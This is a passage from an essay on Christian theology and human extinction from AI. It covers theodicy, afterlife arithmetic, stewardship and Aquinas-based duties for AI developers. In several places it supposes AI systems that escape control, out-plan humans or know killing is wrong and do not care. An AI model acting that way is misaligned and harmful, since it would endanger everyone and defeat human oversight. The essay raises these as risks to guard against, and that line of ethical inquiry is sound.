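Adams calls the worst evils horrors, meaning those that give us reason to doubt whether the life of anyone who suffers or commits them could be a great good to that person on the whole. One of her examples is the explosion of nuclear bombs over populated areas. *Marilyn McCord Adams on Horrendous Evils* quotes her verdict that the standard solutions are "powerless in the face of horrendous evils".

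Adams distinguishes God's goodness to the world as a whole from his goodness to each individual, which *Evil and the limits of theology* treats as one of her key moves. A world might be excellent overall and still ruin some of the people in it, and Adams thinks a loving God would not settle for that. So she sets aside the question of why God permits horrors and asks whether he could still make every victim's life worth having.

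Adams doubts that anything on earth could make up for such horrors. She mentions Holocaust survivors who built careers and had children but felt empty, because they could no longer trust anyone enough to love. Only closeness to God, she thinks, is a great enough good. Christ suffered a horror on the cross, so victims may come to see even their worst moments as moments God shared with them. Most victims could hardly come to see this before death, and Adams says in *Horrors in theological context* that her approach looks forward to bodily resurrection and the life to come.

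If Adams is right, extinction may add little to the problem. A God who can restore one victim of a bombing can restore eight billion people, including all those who had no say. Some would have more to recover from than others. Adams says that horrors can harm people from outside, by destroying the society in which they found their purpose. If people had months of warning, teachers, builders and parents everywhere would watch their purpose disappear in this way. But God could still make good their loss.

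Her account applies less well to the generations who would never be born. They would have no lives for God to mend, so if their absence is a loss, it is a loss to the world rather than to any victim. She also doesn't explain why God would let things go so wrong, only how he could put them right.

### A God who gave up his power

Hans Jonas's mother was murdered at Auschwitz. In his 1984 lecture "The Concept of God after Auschwitz", he argued that after what happened there, nobody could still believe that God is at once perfectly good, all-powerful and to some degree understandable. Jonas thought a Jew had to keep believing that God is good and partly understandable, so he gave up the belief that God is all-powerful.

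He explained this with a myth of his own. When God made the world, he handed himself over to it completely and kept no power to steer it. Life evolved by chance, and eventually human beings appeared. According to *In the Horizon of the Powerless God*, God trembles at their arrival, because with reason and freedom they can end his venture. The future of life on earth is then entirely their responsibility.

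Jonas's God can't be said to permit extinction, because he gave up the power to prevent it. Process theologians hold a similar view, but they think God never had the power to compel. Jonas rejected the idea that God still has the power to intervene and is merely holding back. He argued that a good God who could intervene would surely have done so at Auschwitz, where no miracle came.

Clavier (2011) thinks that Jonas's reasons may move us to compassion but don't show that God is unable to intervene. Jonas also argued on logical grounds that power exists only where something resists it, so a being with all the power would have nothing to use it on. Even if this is correct, it shows only that God can't have all the power there is. A God with a small part of it could still intervene, for instance by switching off a computer.

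*The concept of God after theodicy*, a Catholic essay, describes Jonas as one of several thinkers who hope to save God by giving up providence. It isn't clear that this works. A captain who throws the lifeboats overboard before sailing can't use their absence as an excuse when the ship sinks. Jonas could answer that God had to give up his power for the world to be truly independent of him. But the world would have been almost as independent if God had kept only the power to prevent human extinction.

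### The species that have already gone

If God governs nature, he has let other species die out. Each of the five great extinction events removed a large share of the species then alive. Evidently his care for creatures does not require him to preserve their species. Christians usually reply that only human beings bear his image, but the strength of this reply depends partly on how evolution works.

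The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if evolution started again, it would almost certainly turn out completely differently. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks that some results were very likely, including sophisticated minds. He argues this partly because the same traits often evolve more than once. One form of photosynthesis, for example, has appeared sixty-five times. He also suspects that mammals would have come to dominate even without the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

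If Conway Morris is right, other intelligent creatures might evolve after us, so God would have less reason to save humanity in particular. If Gould is right, we are a fluke that nature would not repeat. Someone who also believes that God intended human beings must then suppose that God steered evolution towards us. The physicist and theologian Robert J. Russell has suggested that God might have done this through single mutations, without breaking any physical law. A God who did that to produce us might well act to preserve us. But *A problem in the theology of providence* points out that, on this view, God steered evolution but did nothing about the suffering along the way.

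Some theologians of evolution emphasize God's presence with creatures more than God's intervention. Arthur Peacocke, a biochemist and Anglican priest, wrote that God suffers in and with every creature. On his view, even the last human being would not die alone. That is a comfort, but it doesn't explain why God would permit the extinction.

### From God's goodness to survival

Believers sometimes argue that human extinction won't happen because God is good and a good God would not permit it. Mackie used the same kind of premise to argue that God does not exist. He reasoned that a good God would permit no evil, yet evil exists. Every believer who answers him has to say that God can permit things we would have expected him to prevent.

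The better a theodicy explains why a good God permits evil, the more it weakens the argument that he would prevent our extinction. If respect for freedom justified God in permitting the Holocaust, it might justify him in permitting extinction. If he can make even the worst horrors good for every victim, he has less reason to prevent them. And if God has no power to intervene, his goodness does not make our survival more likely.

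So a believer who wants to keep the argument has to show that extinction is different from the catastrophes God has already permitted. Riedener gives the best reasons for thinking so, although he rejects the conclusion. Following Aquinas, he says that human beings are the only bodily creatures who can know God. Without us, nothing in the physical world would be made in God's image, and that would change the kind of universe God has. On this view, the difference between a thousand people and none is, in one respect, greater than the difference between eight billion and a thousand.

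The finality of extinction seems to support the same conclusion, though extinction is final only for us. It would leave no survivors through whom God could bring some good out of it, as he could after every earlier disaster. But a God who can raise the dead could restore the whole species whenever he liked, so Christians have less reason than atheists to think the loss could never be repaired.

How much past catastrophes should weaken someone's confidence depends on why they were confident. Before learning any history, two believers might both be 90 per cent sure that God would prevent human extinction, but for different reasons.

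| What God would prevent | First believer | Second believer |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe that kills millions, including extinction | 80% | 10% |
| Extinction, but not smaller catastrophes | 10% | 80% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

Then they learn about the Second World War, which rules out the first row. The first believer is left with two equally likely possibilities, so her confidence that God would prevent extinction drops to 50 per cent. The second believer's confidence is almost unchanged at 80 ÷ (80 + 10), or about 89 per cent.

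Suppose the risk from AI would be ten per cent if God did nothing. The first believer should put it at five per cent and the second at about 1.1 per cent. Their belief in God gives both reason to think survival more likely, but neither can ignore the risk. The second believer also has to defend her 80 per cent, and she can't do it by appealing to God's goodness in general, because that appeal misled the first.

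Ozy Brennan suggests another way belief in God could make survival more likely. In *Christians and effective altruism*, Brennan writes that for secular people, human values are one complicated set of goals among many similar sets, most of them disastrous, so it is hard to give an AI exactly the right one. Most Christians think morality is a fact about the universe. If so, the right goals would stand out from the others, and alignment should be easier. One of Brennan's readers disagreed and thought a superintelligent AI might be the Antichrist.

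Brennan's argument addresses only the difficulty of finding out what is right, but a machine could know that killing everyone is wrong and not care. Christians have particular reason to take this possibility seriously, since they traditionally believe that the devil is far more intelligent than we are and knows what God wants.

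## Does belief in an afterlife make extinction less bad?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Almost everyone agrees that a war that kills 99 per cent of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He believed the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone was far greater.

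Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives rough estimates of the years of life lost to extinction and to a war that humanity survives. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, there would be 10 billion billion years of human life in total. If a war killed 99 per cent of people and humanity took a thousand years to recover, we would lose just under 8,000 billion years of life. Extinction would lose us more than a million times as many.

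These calculations leave out any life after death. Ozy Brennan notes in *Christians and effective altruism* that the case for making AI risk an overwhelming priority rests partly on the belief that extinction would "destroy all value in the universe". Extinction would not destroy all value if the dead live on with God.

### The living and the unborn

Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent anyone else from being born. An afterlife may make the deaths less bad, but it could make the missing births much worse.

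On the usual view, death harms people by taking away good things they would otherwise have had. Someone who dies at forty and goes to heaven may lose forty years on earth, but she gains something far better. Paul writes in Philippians 1 that to die is gain and that he would rather be with Christ, but he expects to stay alive because his readers need him. That is a good reason for one person to go on living, but a weaker one for humanity as a whole, because if everyone died together, nobody would be left in need.

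Belief in an afterlife doesn't make it acceptable to kill people who are going to heaven. *The Afterlife Dilemma* (2022) raises a similar problem for Christians who campaign against abortion and believe that embryos go to heaven when they die. Most Christians would answer that killing is wrong wherever the victim goes next. Many also believe that people must come to faith before they die, so a sudden extinction would take away that chance from everyone who had not yet done so.

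As for the unborn, Riedener calculates that 100 million billion people could live over the next billion years. If each of them would have gone to heaven, extinction would prevent that many eternal lives, and the difference Parfit pointed out would be even greater than he thought.

The absence of future people may not be a loss, since people who never exist don't miss anything. Riedener suspects that Christian love is more about "making people happy than about making happy people". But Christians usually think God did something good when he created people to share his life, even though nobody would have missed it if he hadn't. That makes it hard for them to say that it doesn't matter at all if future people never exist.

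### If some people go to hell

The table covers a hundred people who will be born only if humanity survives. It counts each person who reaches heaven as +1 and leaves out their earthly lives, which are too short to matter much in comparison. Nobody knows how bad hell is compared with how good heaven is, so the table uses two guesses.

| Where the hundred people go | Total if hell is as bad as heaven is good | Total if hell is five times as bad |
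|---|---|---|
| All to heaven | +100 | +100 |
| 80 to heaven, 20 to hell | +60 | −20 |
| 20 to heaven, 80 to hell | −60 | −380 |

A positive total means it would be a loss if these people were never born, and a negative total means it would be better. If everyone reaches heaven, extinction is a disaster on either guess. If most people go to hell, the total is negative, so extinction would be better. In the middle case, the answer depends on how bad hell is.

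Many Christians have believed something like the bottom row. According to *Life Everlasting*, a Catholic treatise, most of the early church fathers and older theologians, including Augustine and Aquinas, thought that only a minority would be saved, though they held this as an opinion, not as revealed truth. They did not conclude that God should have stopped creating people, and they would probably have rejected the sum, because they thought hell was a just punishment and not simply suffering to subtract from the joys of heaven.

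Even someone who accepts the calculation has no reason to kill anybody. The calculation is about people who don't exist yet, and if an AI system killed everyone, the unconverted would also go to hell with no more time to repent.

Pettigrew reaches a similarly disturbing result without mentioning hell. Efforts to secure a long, happy future also make a long, miserable one slightly more likely, such as one in which a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else. People who dislike risk give extra weight to the worst outcomes. His example is a birdwatcher who must choose between seeing 49 new species for certain and an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble yields 50 species on average, but a cautious person might sensibly refuse it. Pettigrew argues that if morality requires this kind of caution, we may do better to hasten extinction than to prevent it, though he also looks for ways to resist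 that conclusion. A cautious person who believes in hell must also consider an even worse outcome.

### Infinite totals

The table treats heaven as a finite good, but heaven is supposed to last forever. If one eternal life has infinite value, then a single saint in heaven makes the total value of history infinite. Another billion years of human life would add nothing, because infinity plus any number is still infinity. If everyone reaches heaven, Parfit's three outcomes all have the same total. If some people go to hell forever, the total is infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value.

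It would be a mistake to conclude that extinction doesn't matter, because the same reasoning would imply that it doesn't matter whether one person or a billion people go to heaven. In the simplest case, we can avoid the problem by comparing two histories person by person. Suppose everyone in the shorter history also lives in the longer one and fares just as well, and the longer one has extra people who all reach heaven. If the extra people count at all, the longer history is better, even though their total value is equal. But we can't use this method to decide whether eighty more people in heaven would justify twenty more in hell.

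### Heavenly roulette

Parents face a small version of this question when they decide whether to have a child. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma argued in *Birth as a Grave Misfortune* (2010) that having children would be wrong if two traditional Christian beliefs were true: that hell is eternal torment, and that only people who come to Christian faith before they die escape it.

In *The Ethics Of Subjecting a Child to the Risk of Eternal Torment*, Himma (2016) defends the argument against Shawn Bawulski. The argument rests on the principle that people shouldn't have a child if they have good reason to think the child is likely to suffer severe harm for as long as it lives. For example, a couple who knew that kidnappers would torture and kill any child they conceived in the next two weeks ought to wait. Only about a third of the world's people call themselves Christians, so if the two beliefs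 are true, a child chosen at random will probably go to hell. Himma thinks Christians should give up one of the two beliefs rather than conclude that having children is wrong.

Bawulski replied that the children of devout Christians have much better odds than that. Himma cites research in which about 82 per cent of adolescents with religious parents tended to be as committed as their parents. Those are roughly the odds of surviving one round of Russian roulette, which he wouldn't play for any prize. He says he would also refuse to be born with five chances in six of eternal bliss and one in six of eternal torment, a gamble he calls "Heavenly Roulette". The gamble is bad on average if hell is more than five times as bad as heaven is good, and a cautious person might refuse it even if hell were less bad than that. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* uses this kind of caution to strengthen Himma's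 argument, so that it no longer depends on the belief that only Christians are saved.

Bawulski also objected that people go to hell because they sin, not because they are born. In reply, Himma imagines parents who know that any child they conceive in a certain fortnight will freely commit crimes and spend most of its life in a harsh prison. He thinks they should wait, even though the child would deserve its punishment, and that seems right.

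Another of Bawulski's objections matters more for extinction. He argues that God also brings children into the world, so if Himma's principle applied to God, God would never create anyone who was going to hell. Himma answers that God may be subject to different moral rules. But a Christian who believes that God knowingly and rightly creates people who will be lost must think that some good justifies it. She therefore has reason to distrust any calculation that implies it would be better if humanity died out.

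Universalists, who believe that everyone will eventually reach heaven, don't have this problem. If they are right, the top row of the table applies and extinction looks like an enormous loss. But Hereth (2022), in *Heavenly Procreation*, defends universalism and still thinks people shouldn't have children on earth, where every child will almost certainly suffer some harm. Hereth suggests that people could have children in heaven instead, where nothing would hurt them.

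If people can be born in heaven, human extinction on earth need not prevent any eternal lives. Most Christians would doubt that people can be born there, since Jesus says in Matthew 22:30 that people do not marry in the resurrection, but God could presumably create new people in heaven without parents. A believer who counts the missing eternal lives as a harm of extinction has to explain why people's lives need to begin on earth. John Hick's idea that a dangerous world forms our characters is one possible explanation.

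### A fixed number of places

Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas believed that God had already settled how many people he would save. In the chapter of *On Rebuke and Grace* titled "The Number of the Predestinated is Certain and Defined", Augustine cites Revelation 3:11, where Christ warns a church to hold on to what it has so that nobody else takes its crown. He reasons that if one person can receive a crown only when another loses it, the number of crowns must be fixed. Aquinas says in *De veritate* that when someone loses a crown he had earned by living justly, God puts another person in his place.

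In *Cur Deus Homo*, written in the 1090s, Anselm explains why there should be a fixed number. God planned heaven for "a certain reasonable and complete number" of rational beings, but some of the angels rebelled and fell, and only human beings could fill the empty places. Augustine had suggested in *The City of God* that the people God saves might outnumber the fallen angels, and Anselm argues that they will.

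Aquinas compares God to a builder in *Whether the number of the predestined is certain?*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*. A builder decides how many rooms a house will have, but uses as many stones as the walls need. In the same way, God decides how many species there will be, and makes as many oxen and flies as it takes to keep their species going. People who will enjoy eternal happiness are more like the rooms, so God chooses their number for its own sake. Aquinas mentions theories that this number equals that of the angels who fell, the angels who stayed loyal, or all the angels God created, but he thinks it better to say that only God knows it.

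This doctrine seems to support the survival guarantee. If some of the people God will save have not been born yet, humanity can't die out before they are. Anselm thinks almost the same thing, that people will keep having children until the number is complete and then stop. But he asks his pupil Boso to treat his argument as only an opinion, unless God reveals something clearer. First Things' *Creation under construction* calls the discussion "very medieval" but says it contains a serious idea, that God delays the end until the heavenly city is full.

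Even if Anselm is right, we can't infer from his doctrine how long humanity will last, because we don't know how many people God intends to save. The last of them may already be alive. If AI killed everyone next year, a believer could say that the number must have been complete, but nothing beforehand could have shown her whether it was.

Augustine evidently thought the City of God might be filled without many more generations. In *On the Good of Marriage*, he answers people who ask what would become of the human race if everyone gave up sex. He wishes everyone would, provided they did it out of love and sincere faith, because then "much more speedily would the City of God be filled" and the end would come sooner. He was imagining the human race ending through universal chastity, not through killing.

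If God always saves exactly as many people as he intended, extinction would not reduce the number of people in heaven. The loss would then consist of earthly lives, and if most people go to hell, there would also be fewer people there. Preventing extinction could still be part of God's plan, though. In the passage that Christianity Today reprints, Aquinas says God saves people through good works, and keeping their ancestors alive could be one of those works.

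### Missionaries or safety researchers?

If hell is real, saving souls may seem more urgent than saving the species. Sampson's *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* puts this challenge even to people who don't believe in hell, asking them to consider a "religious catastrophe" in which trillions of people go to hell for rejecting the true God or religion. This would be worse than extinction, because the amount of life lost to extinction would be finite.

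Sampson, a philosopher at Purdue University, also thinks such a catastrophe is likely enough to take seriously. At least 57 per cent of people are Christians or Muslims. In a survey of professional philosophers, about 19 per cent accepted or leaned towards belief in God, and if a third of those believe in hell, they make up about 6 per cent of all philosophers. He compares this figure with estimates of one in ten for an AI catastrophe and one in a thousand for nuclear war. He concludes that secular effective altruists should either fund missionaries or stop working on most of the risks they care about.

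The 6 per cent figure is a weak basis for this because it estimates how many philosophers believe in hell, not how likely they are to be right. One reader of Sampson's summary also objected that missionaries for the wrong religion might send more people to hell. Sampson replies that one should give most to the religion most likely to be true. He points out that anyone would prefer a one-in-three chance of infinite bliss to a one-in-10,000 chance, even though both gambles have infinite expected value.

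Infinite stakes alone don't justify funding missionaries ahead of AI safety research. That research might also help somebody reach heaven by keeping her alive long enough to repent, so it has infinite expected value too. A donor therefore has to compare how many people each option is likely to help.

Suppose she can pay either for a mission that brings a million people to heaven who would otherwise go to hell, or for research that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. Using Riedener's figure of 100 million billion future people, the research would lead on average to 100 billion more births. If only one in a thousand of those people reached heaven, that would be 100 million people, a hundred times as many as the mission would save, but the other 99.9 billion would go to hell.

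So a donor who counts only the people in heaven should choose the research, while one who also counts the people in hell might choose the mission. The mission moves people from hell to heaven without adding anyone to hell, so it does good in either of the lower two rows of the table. If everyone reaches heaven anyway, the mission saves nobody, and if God has fixed the number of the saved, neither option can increase it.

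Other Christians reject this kind of arithmetic altogether. Joe Carter, an American pastor, calls it "silly and morally obtuse" to put possible future people ahead of the poor (*How Eschatology Affects Effective Altruism*, Religion & Liberty Online). He expects Christians to keep helping people whose needs others dismiss as "rounding errors". He also says that Christianity and its followers "will be around to the end", which assumes the survival that others are trying to secure.

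Carter has a point about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations. But if Evan Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, the probability isn't tiny, and the people in danger include everyone Carter wants to help. Their deaths would be worth preventing even without counting future generations.

### Reasons that don't depend on totals

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses the word "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after we die. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he asks us to imagine learning that we will live as long as we expected, but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after our death. He thinks many people would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in starting work on a treatment that would take decades. If he is right, much of the meaning in our lives depends on people living after us. Someone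 who expects to go to heaven has other sources of meaning, but she would still have little reason to look for a cure that nobody would live to use.

The Christian philosopher Robert Adams also gives reasons to care about the future that don't depend on adding up happiness. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a review of Parfit's book, he describes humanity's future as a project that people share, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope of a more just society and the lives of our grandchildren. Extinction would end that project on earth even if everyone who had worked on it went to heaven.

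Riedener finds two more reasons in Aquinas. Aquinas thinks having children is a duty for humanity as a whole, though not for each person, so a species that wiped itself out would have failed to do what God made it to do. It would also be guilty of pride, the sin of claiming powers that belong to God. If people died out because they had built machines they couldn't control, they would have overestimated their mastery and, in effect, made a decision about life and death for everyone. Riedener leaves aside what changes if the dead live on, but the second reason doesn't seem to depend on that, since a developer whose AI system killed everyone would have had no right to take the risk even if all her victims went to heaven.

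## What does stewardship require in the face of extinction risk?

If developers have no right to stake everyone's life, their power over the world must have limits. Christians usually look for those limits in the first two chapters of Genesis. In Genesis 1:28 God tells human beings to fill the earth and "subdue it", and to rule over every living thing. In Genesis 2:15 he puts Adam in the garden of Eden to "till it and keep it".

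"Subdue" is a harsh word in Hebrew, and biblical writers also use it for conquering a country or forcing people into slavery. The verb for "rule" can describe good or bad government. It appears in Psalm 72, a prayer for a king who rescues the poor, and Ezekiel uses it of leaders who treat their people brutally. The permission in Genesis 1 is also limited, because in the next verse God gives human beings only plants to eat, and he doesn't allow them meat until after the Flood. "Keep" means to guard or look after, and Cain uses the same verb when he asks whether he is his brother's keeper.

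### Lynn White's charge

In *The Historical Roots of Our Ecological Crisis* (1967), the medieval historian Lynn White accused Christianity of teaching people to exploit nature. On his reading of Genesis, God made everything on earth for human benefit and rule. Pagans had believed that each tree and stream had a guardian spirit, which they had to placate before cutting the tree or damming the stream. He argued that Christianity ended this belief, so people could use nature without worrying about its feelings. White concluded that Christianity "bears a huge burden of guilt".

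Some of White's evidence comes from farming. By the late seventh century, peasants in northern Europe were using a heavy plough that turned the soil over and normally needed eight oxen. No peasant owned eight, so they pooled their animals, and White thinks they began dividing the land by what each contributed rather than by what each family needed. He also noticed that by about 830, Frankish calendars showed men ploughing, felling trees and butchering pigs, whereas older calendars had shown the months as passive figures.

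White acknowledged that Greek-speaking Christians in the East were just as devout but produced hardly any new technology after the late seventh century. He suggested that this was because Greek saints contemplate while Western saints act. Since both groups read Genesis, the contrast still counts against blaming it. Northern peasants may also have needed the new plough mainly because their soil was wet and sticky.

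White was a churchman and wanted Christians to rethink their faith. He proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists because Francis believed in humility "not merely for the individual but for man as a species".

### Creation care

The American evangelical Francis Schaeffer replied in *Pollution and the Death of Man* (1970). He agreed that Christians had often treated nature badly, but argued that nature has value because God made it and that people hold it in trust. He also attacked paganism at length. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (2014) recommends that part of the book to anyone who wonders why many evangelicals reject environmentalism as a false religion. Evangelicals who accept the duty to look after nature often call it "creation care".

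Pope Francis (2015), in *Laudato si'*, answered the same charge. He admitted that Christians had sometimes misread the Bible, and said they must read the command to rule together with the command to till and keep. His main argument is that the earth belongs to God, who tells the Israelites in Leviticus 25:23 that the land is his and that they are only "strangers and sojourners". A community may therefore take what it needs to live on, but must keep the earth fruitful for later generations.

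White later said he was amused by how quickly the churches had given up dominion for trusteeship.

### From a garden to a machine

Parts of this theology apply easily to dangerous technology, which Francis had in mind. He lists nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology among humanity's new powers, and warns that "nothing ensures" people will use them wisely. He also repeats an earlier pope's statement that the church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction".

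Francis wants people to assess a project's dangers before they draw up the business plan, and to ask who will pay if it goes wrong. If the evidence suggests serious and irreversible damage, he wants them to halt or change the project without waiting for proof. The developers then have to show that it is safe. He cites the 1992 Rio Declaration but goes further, since the declaration says only that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective precautions. Francis was writing about the environment, but if governments applied his rule to AI, they would have to stop any system that might kill everyone until its makers had shown conclusively that it would not. Evan Hubinger's account of alignment implies that nobody could yet show this for superintelligence.

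Other parts of creation care fit AI badly. Adam did not choose whether there should be a garden, but people can choose not to build a superintelligence. Land tends to recover when people leave it alone, which is why the Israelites rested their fields every seventh year, whereas safety researchers fear leaving a powerful AI system unsupervised. The animals in Genesis 1 also cannot take over from humans, but a machine that could out-plan us might put us in their place, depending on how kindly it treated us.

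The idea of stewardship also gives unclear guidance about risk. A trustee shouldn't gamble with other people's property. Yet in the parable of the talents, in Matthew 25, a master rewards two servants who trade with his money and punishes the one who buries it. A developer who hoped to cure diseases could say that shelving her system would be like burying the money. But the master calls the sums "a few things", so the servants had apparently not staked everything he owned.

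The Reformed theologian Maaike Harmsen thinks longtermism agrees with the biblical call to be good stewards. In Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley's New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024), she calls it a useful corrective for believers who concentrate on evangelism and forget God's first command to humanity. She may be right, but stewards who care about the future still need to know which risks they may take.

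### Riedener's three arguments

Riedener draws on Thomas Aquinas to define the duty more exactly. Riedener considers only extinction that humans cause and that leaves no other intelligence in our place, and he asks what humanity owes as a group.

His argument from our natural end starts with Aquinas's belief that God governs the universe by a plan. We can't see the plan, but we can learn something about it from what creatures naturally seek, much as we know the sun by its rays. Human beings seek to stay alive, to have and raise children, and to know the truth about God. Aquinas therefore thinks the species has a duty to have children. If we wiped ourselves out, we would permanently fail in that duty and in every other purpose we have on earth, since they all require us to be alive.

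Not every Christian would call an end to childbearing a failure. Augustine would have welcomed it if it came through universal chastity, and Riedener notes that Paul seems to have thought it best for everyone to be celibate. Aquinas expected history to stop once God had saved as many people as he intended. For these writers, the objection to extinction would have to be that humans had ended history on their own authority.

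This is close to Riedener's argument from pride. Aquinas calls pride the worst of sins because a proud person refuses to accept his place under God, while other sinners may only be weak or ignorant. Riedener sees pride both in overconfidence in our inventions and in making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Aquinas uses this idea of God's authority to argue against suicide in *Homicide*, a question of the *Summa Theologiae*. He compares someone who kills himself to a stranger who kills another man's servant, because life is God's gift and stays under God's power.

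The charge of overconfidence doesn't fit everyone. An engineer who releases a system she thinks has a ten per cent chance of killing everyone may have judged her control over it accurately, but she still had no right to make that decision about other people's lives.

Finally, Riedener argues that extinction would remove the most valuable part of the physical world, human beings, who are the only creatures in it that can know God and so bear his image. Aquinas thinks this capacity also made it fitting for Christ to become human rather than another animal. For Aquinas, a world full of flourishing societies differs in kind from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, because nothing in the lizard's world bears God's image. For a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total well-being, the first world is better only by degree.

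Aquinas also teaches in *Homicide* that plants exist for animals and animals for us, so a man who kills his neighbour's ox wrongs only the neighbour. This is the attitude White was complaining about, and Riedener doesn't defend it. He suggests that we could be uniquely valuable and still have to rule animals as loving guardians. That seems reasonable, since a gardener can matter more than the garden without being free to wreck it.

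He also thinks non-Christians can accept his conclusion. In *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (Riedener, 2021), the version he published as a book chapter, he recommends it to everyone who sees humanity as "immensely valuable yet fallen and fragile".

### Meaning no harm

Hardly anyone who builds AI intends to kill everybody, and Aquinas thought intentions matter. He says a man may defend himself with force that kills his attacker, as long as he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later theologians developed this into the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a good aim even when the person foresees that it will also do harm. A developer might say she intends only to cure diseases.

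Riedener replies that you may not speed through a pedestrian crossing because you want to be on time for a faculty meeting. In a passage that the blog The World Perceived (2020) reprints, Aquinas holds a man who kills by accident responsible if he was doing something unlawful or did not take due care, so good intentions alone do not excuse him. He is not guilty if his work was lawful and he took due care.

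Riedener draws on Aquinas to decide when someone may accept a foreseen harm. He asks how good the intended result is, how bad the harm is, and whether achieving the good requires the harmful act. He thinks humanity's present conduct fails this test, because safety research and international agreements would reduce the danger while sacrificing little of the benefit. AI companies in a race might disagree that the loss would be small. If a system would have produced medicines, a two-year delay can lead to deaths that those medicines would have prevented.

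### A duty stricter than charity

Christians have some choice about whom to help, and Aquinas thinks they should favour the people closest to them, but the duty not to kill allows no such choice. Riedener points out that an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is just as wrong as one that will kill someone in a month. He thinks the duty to avoid causing extinction is of this stricter kind, so people can't put it off on the grounds that extinction seems remote, or that poverty and a neighbour's grief seem more pressing.

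The duty also has limits, because Aquinas holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Riedener says that a utilitarian should presumably kill an innocent scientist if that would make extinction less likely, but a Christian may not. *Homicide* also forbids private individuals to kill the guilty, so this duty could not justify murdering a reckless executive. Aquinas forbids lying too, so campaigners may not exaggerate the odds to frighten the public.

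Christians may not steal for the cause either. Harmsen recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried gave effective altruism and longtermism as reasons for founding FTX, his cryptocurrency company, and then committed an enormous fraud. But Aquinas says elsewhere in the *Summa* that taking another person's property to meet an urgent need, one's own or a neighbour's, is not really stealing. This might excuse an engineer who cut the power to an escaping AI system without its owner's permission, but it would hardly excuse someone who defrauded investors to pay for safety research.

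Riedener thinks these limits cost little in practice, since people can do research, campaign and negotiate treaties without breaking any of them.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose the director of an AI laboratory could release a system that would lead to cures for 100 million people who would otherwise die, but that has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected deaths from releasing it would be 8 million, far fewer than the number saved. If she also counted the 100 million billion future people in Riedener's estimate, the expected loss would be 100 trillion lives.

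Riedener would first ask whether she could get the cures more safely. Suppose two more years of testing would cut the risk to one in ten thousand, but 5 million patients would die waiting. Testing would save 7.2 million people on average:

(0.001 − 0.0001) × 8 billion = 7.2 million

So the director should test the system first, even if she counts only people now alive. But if 10 million patients would die waiting, the same calculation would favour releasing it at once. Riedener could answer that extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, for the reasons he has given. That is a fair answer, but even a strict duty then involves weighing benefits against risks. The director isn't permitted to offset her carelessness with good deeds elsewhere, but she can't tell how much care she owes without comparing what her system would do for patients with what it might do to everyone.

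She also has to consider who takes the risk. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in a thousand if the patient agrees. With AI, billions of healthy people would share the danger, and nobody has asked them. Aquinas says in *Homicide* that a private person may do what benefits the community as long as it harms nobody. If it would harm someone, the decision belongs to whoever has charge of the whole community. He was writing about executing criminals, but the principle suggests that a company can't authorise itself to put everyone in danger. It is less clear who could authorise this, since no government has charge of the whole human race.

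### Does the duty forbid all risk?

Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent*, argues for a stricter reading of Aquinas, in which no good result can justify an act that foreseeably kills innocent people, even if their deaths are only probable. Augustine, by contrast, seems to have accepted that a just war may kill innocent people whom nobody means to harm. In Aquinas's example of self-defence, the person killed is an attacker, who is not innocent. When Aquinas discusses Jesus's parable of the weeds among the wheat, he says it is better to let wicked people live than to kill good people along with them.

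Weiss admits that Aquinas never says outright whether soldiers may cause such deaths. If Weiss is right about Aquinas's principles, Riedener's three questions are too lenient, and the director must not release her system no matter how many patients it would cure, at least if extinction is probable enough to count.

The duty can't forbid every risk, though. Every driver has some chance of killing a pedestrian, and every couple who have a child run a tiny risk that the child will grow up to build an AI that causes human extinction. Aquinas says that harmful results which follow an act "by accident and seldom" do not make it worse. Riedener rejects this, because throwing stones off a cliff would be wrong even if it killed somebody below only five per cent of the time. He thinks we should now use expected value, which multiplies how bad a result is by how likely it is. That corrects Aquinas's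 mistake, but Riedener doesn't say how small a risk of extinction has to be before a careful developer may accept it.

One in a thousand is surely too high. By the estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, so this single release would be at least as dangerous as 870 years of natural hazards. Other developers would also claim the same allowance. If twenty companies each released one such system a year for ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance that one of the systems killed everyone would be:

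1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 per cent

A safe limit therefore has to cover all developers together, which none of them can arrange alone.

### Who bears the duty?

Riedener can call reducing the risk a strict duty because he treats humanity as a single agent that must not destroy itself. That duty is harder to assign to individuals. The director plainly has it, because she must not kill people, and so do the officials who license her system. But a nurse who has nothing to do with AI and gives money to safety research is helping to prevent something that other people might do, which looks more like rescuing strangers than like refraining from killing them. She could reasonably weigh safety research against other good causes. Riedener concludes that Christians have strong reasons to fund work on existential risk ahead of disaster relief, but his argument about humanity as a whole doesn't show that the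 nurse has such reasons.

The director may reply that if she stops, a less careful rival will build the same system. Taking over a dangerous activity does sometimes make it safer. A passenger who takes the wheel from a drunk bus driver is not being careless, even if she drives imperfectly. But the comparison holds only if the director replaces her rival, as the passenger replaces the driver. If the rival carries on anyway, her project adds a second danger without removing the first.

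### If machines succeed us

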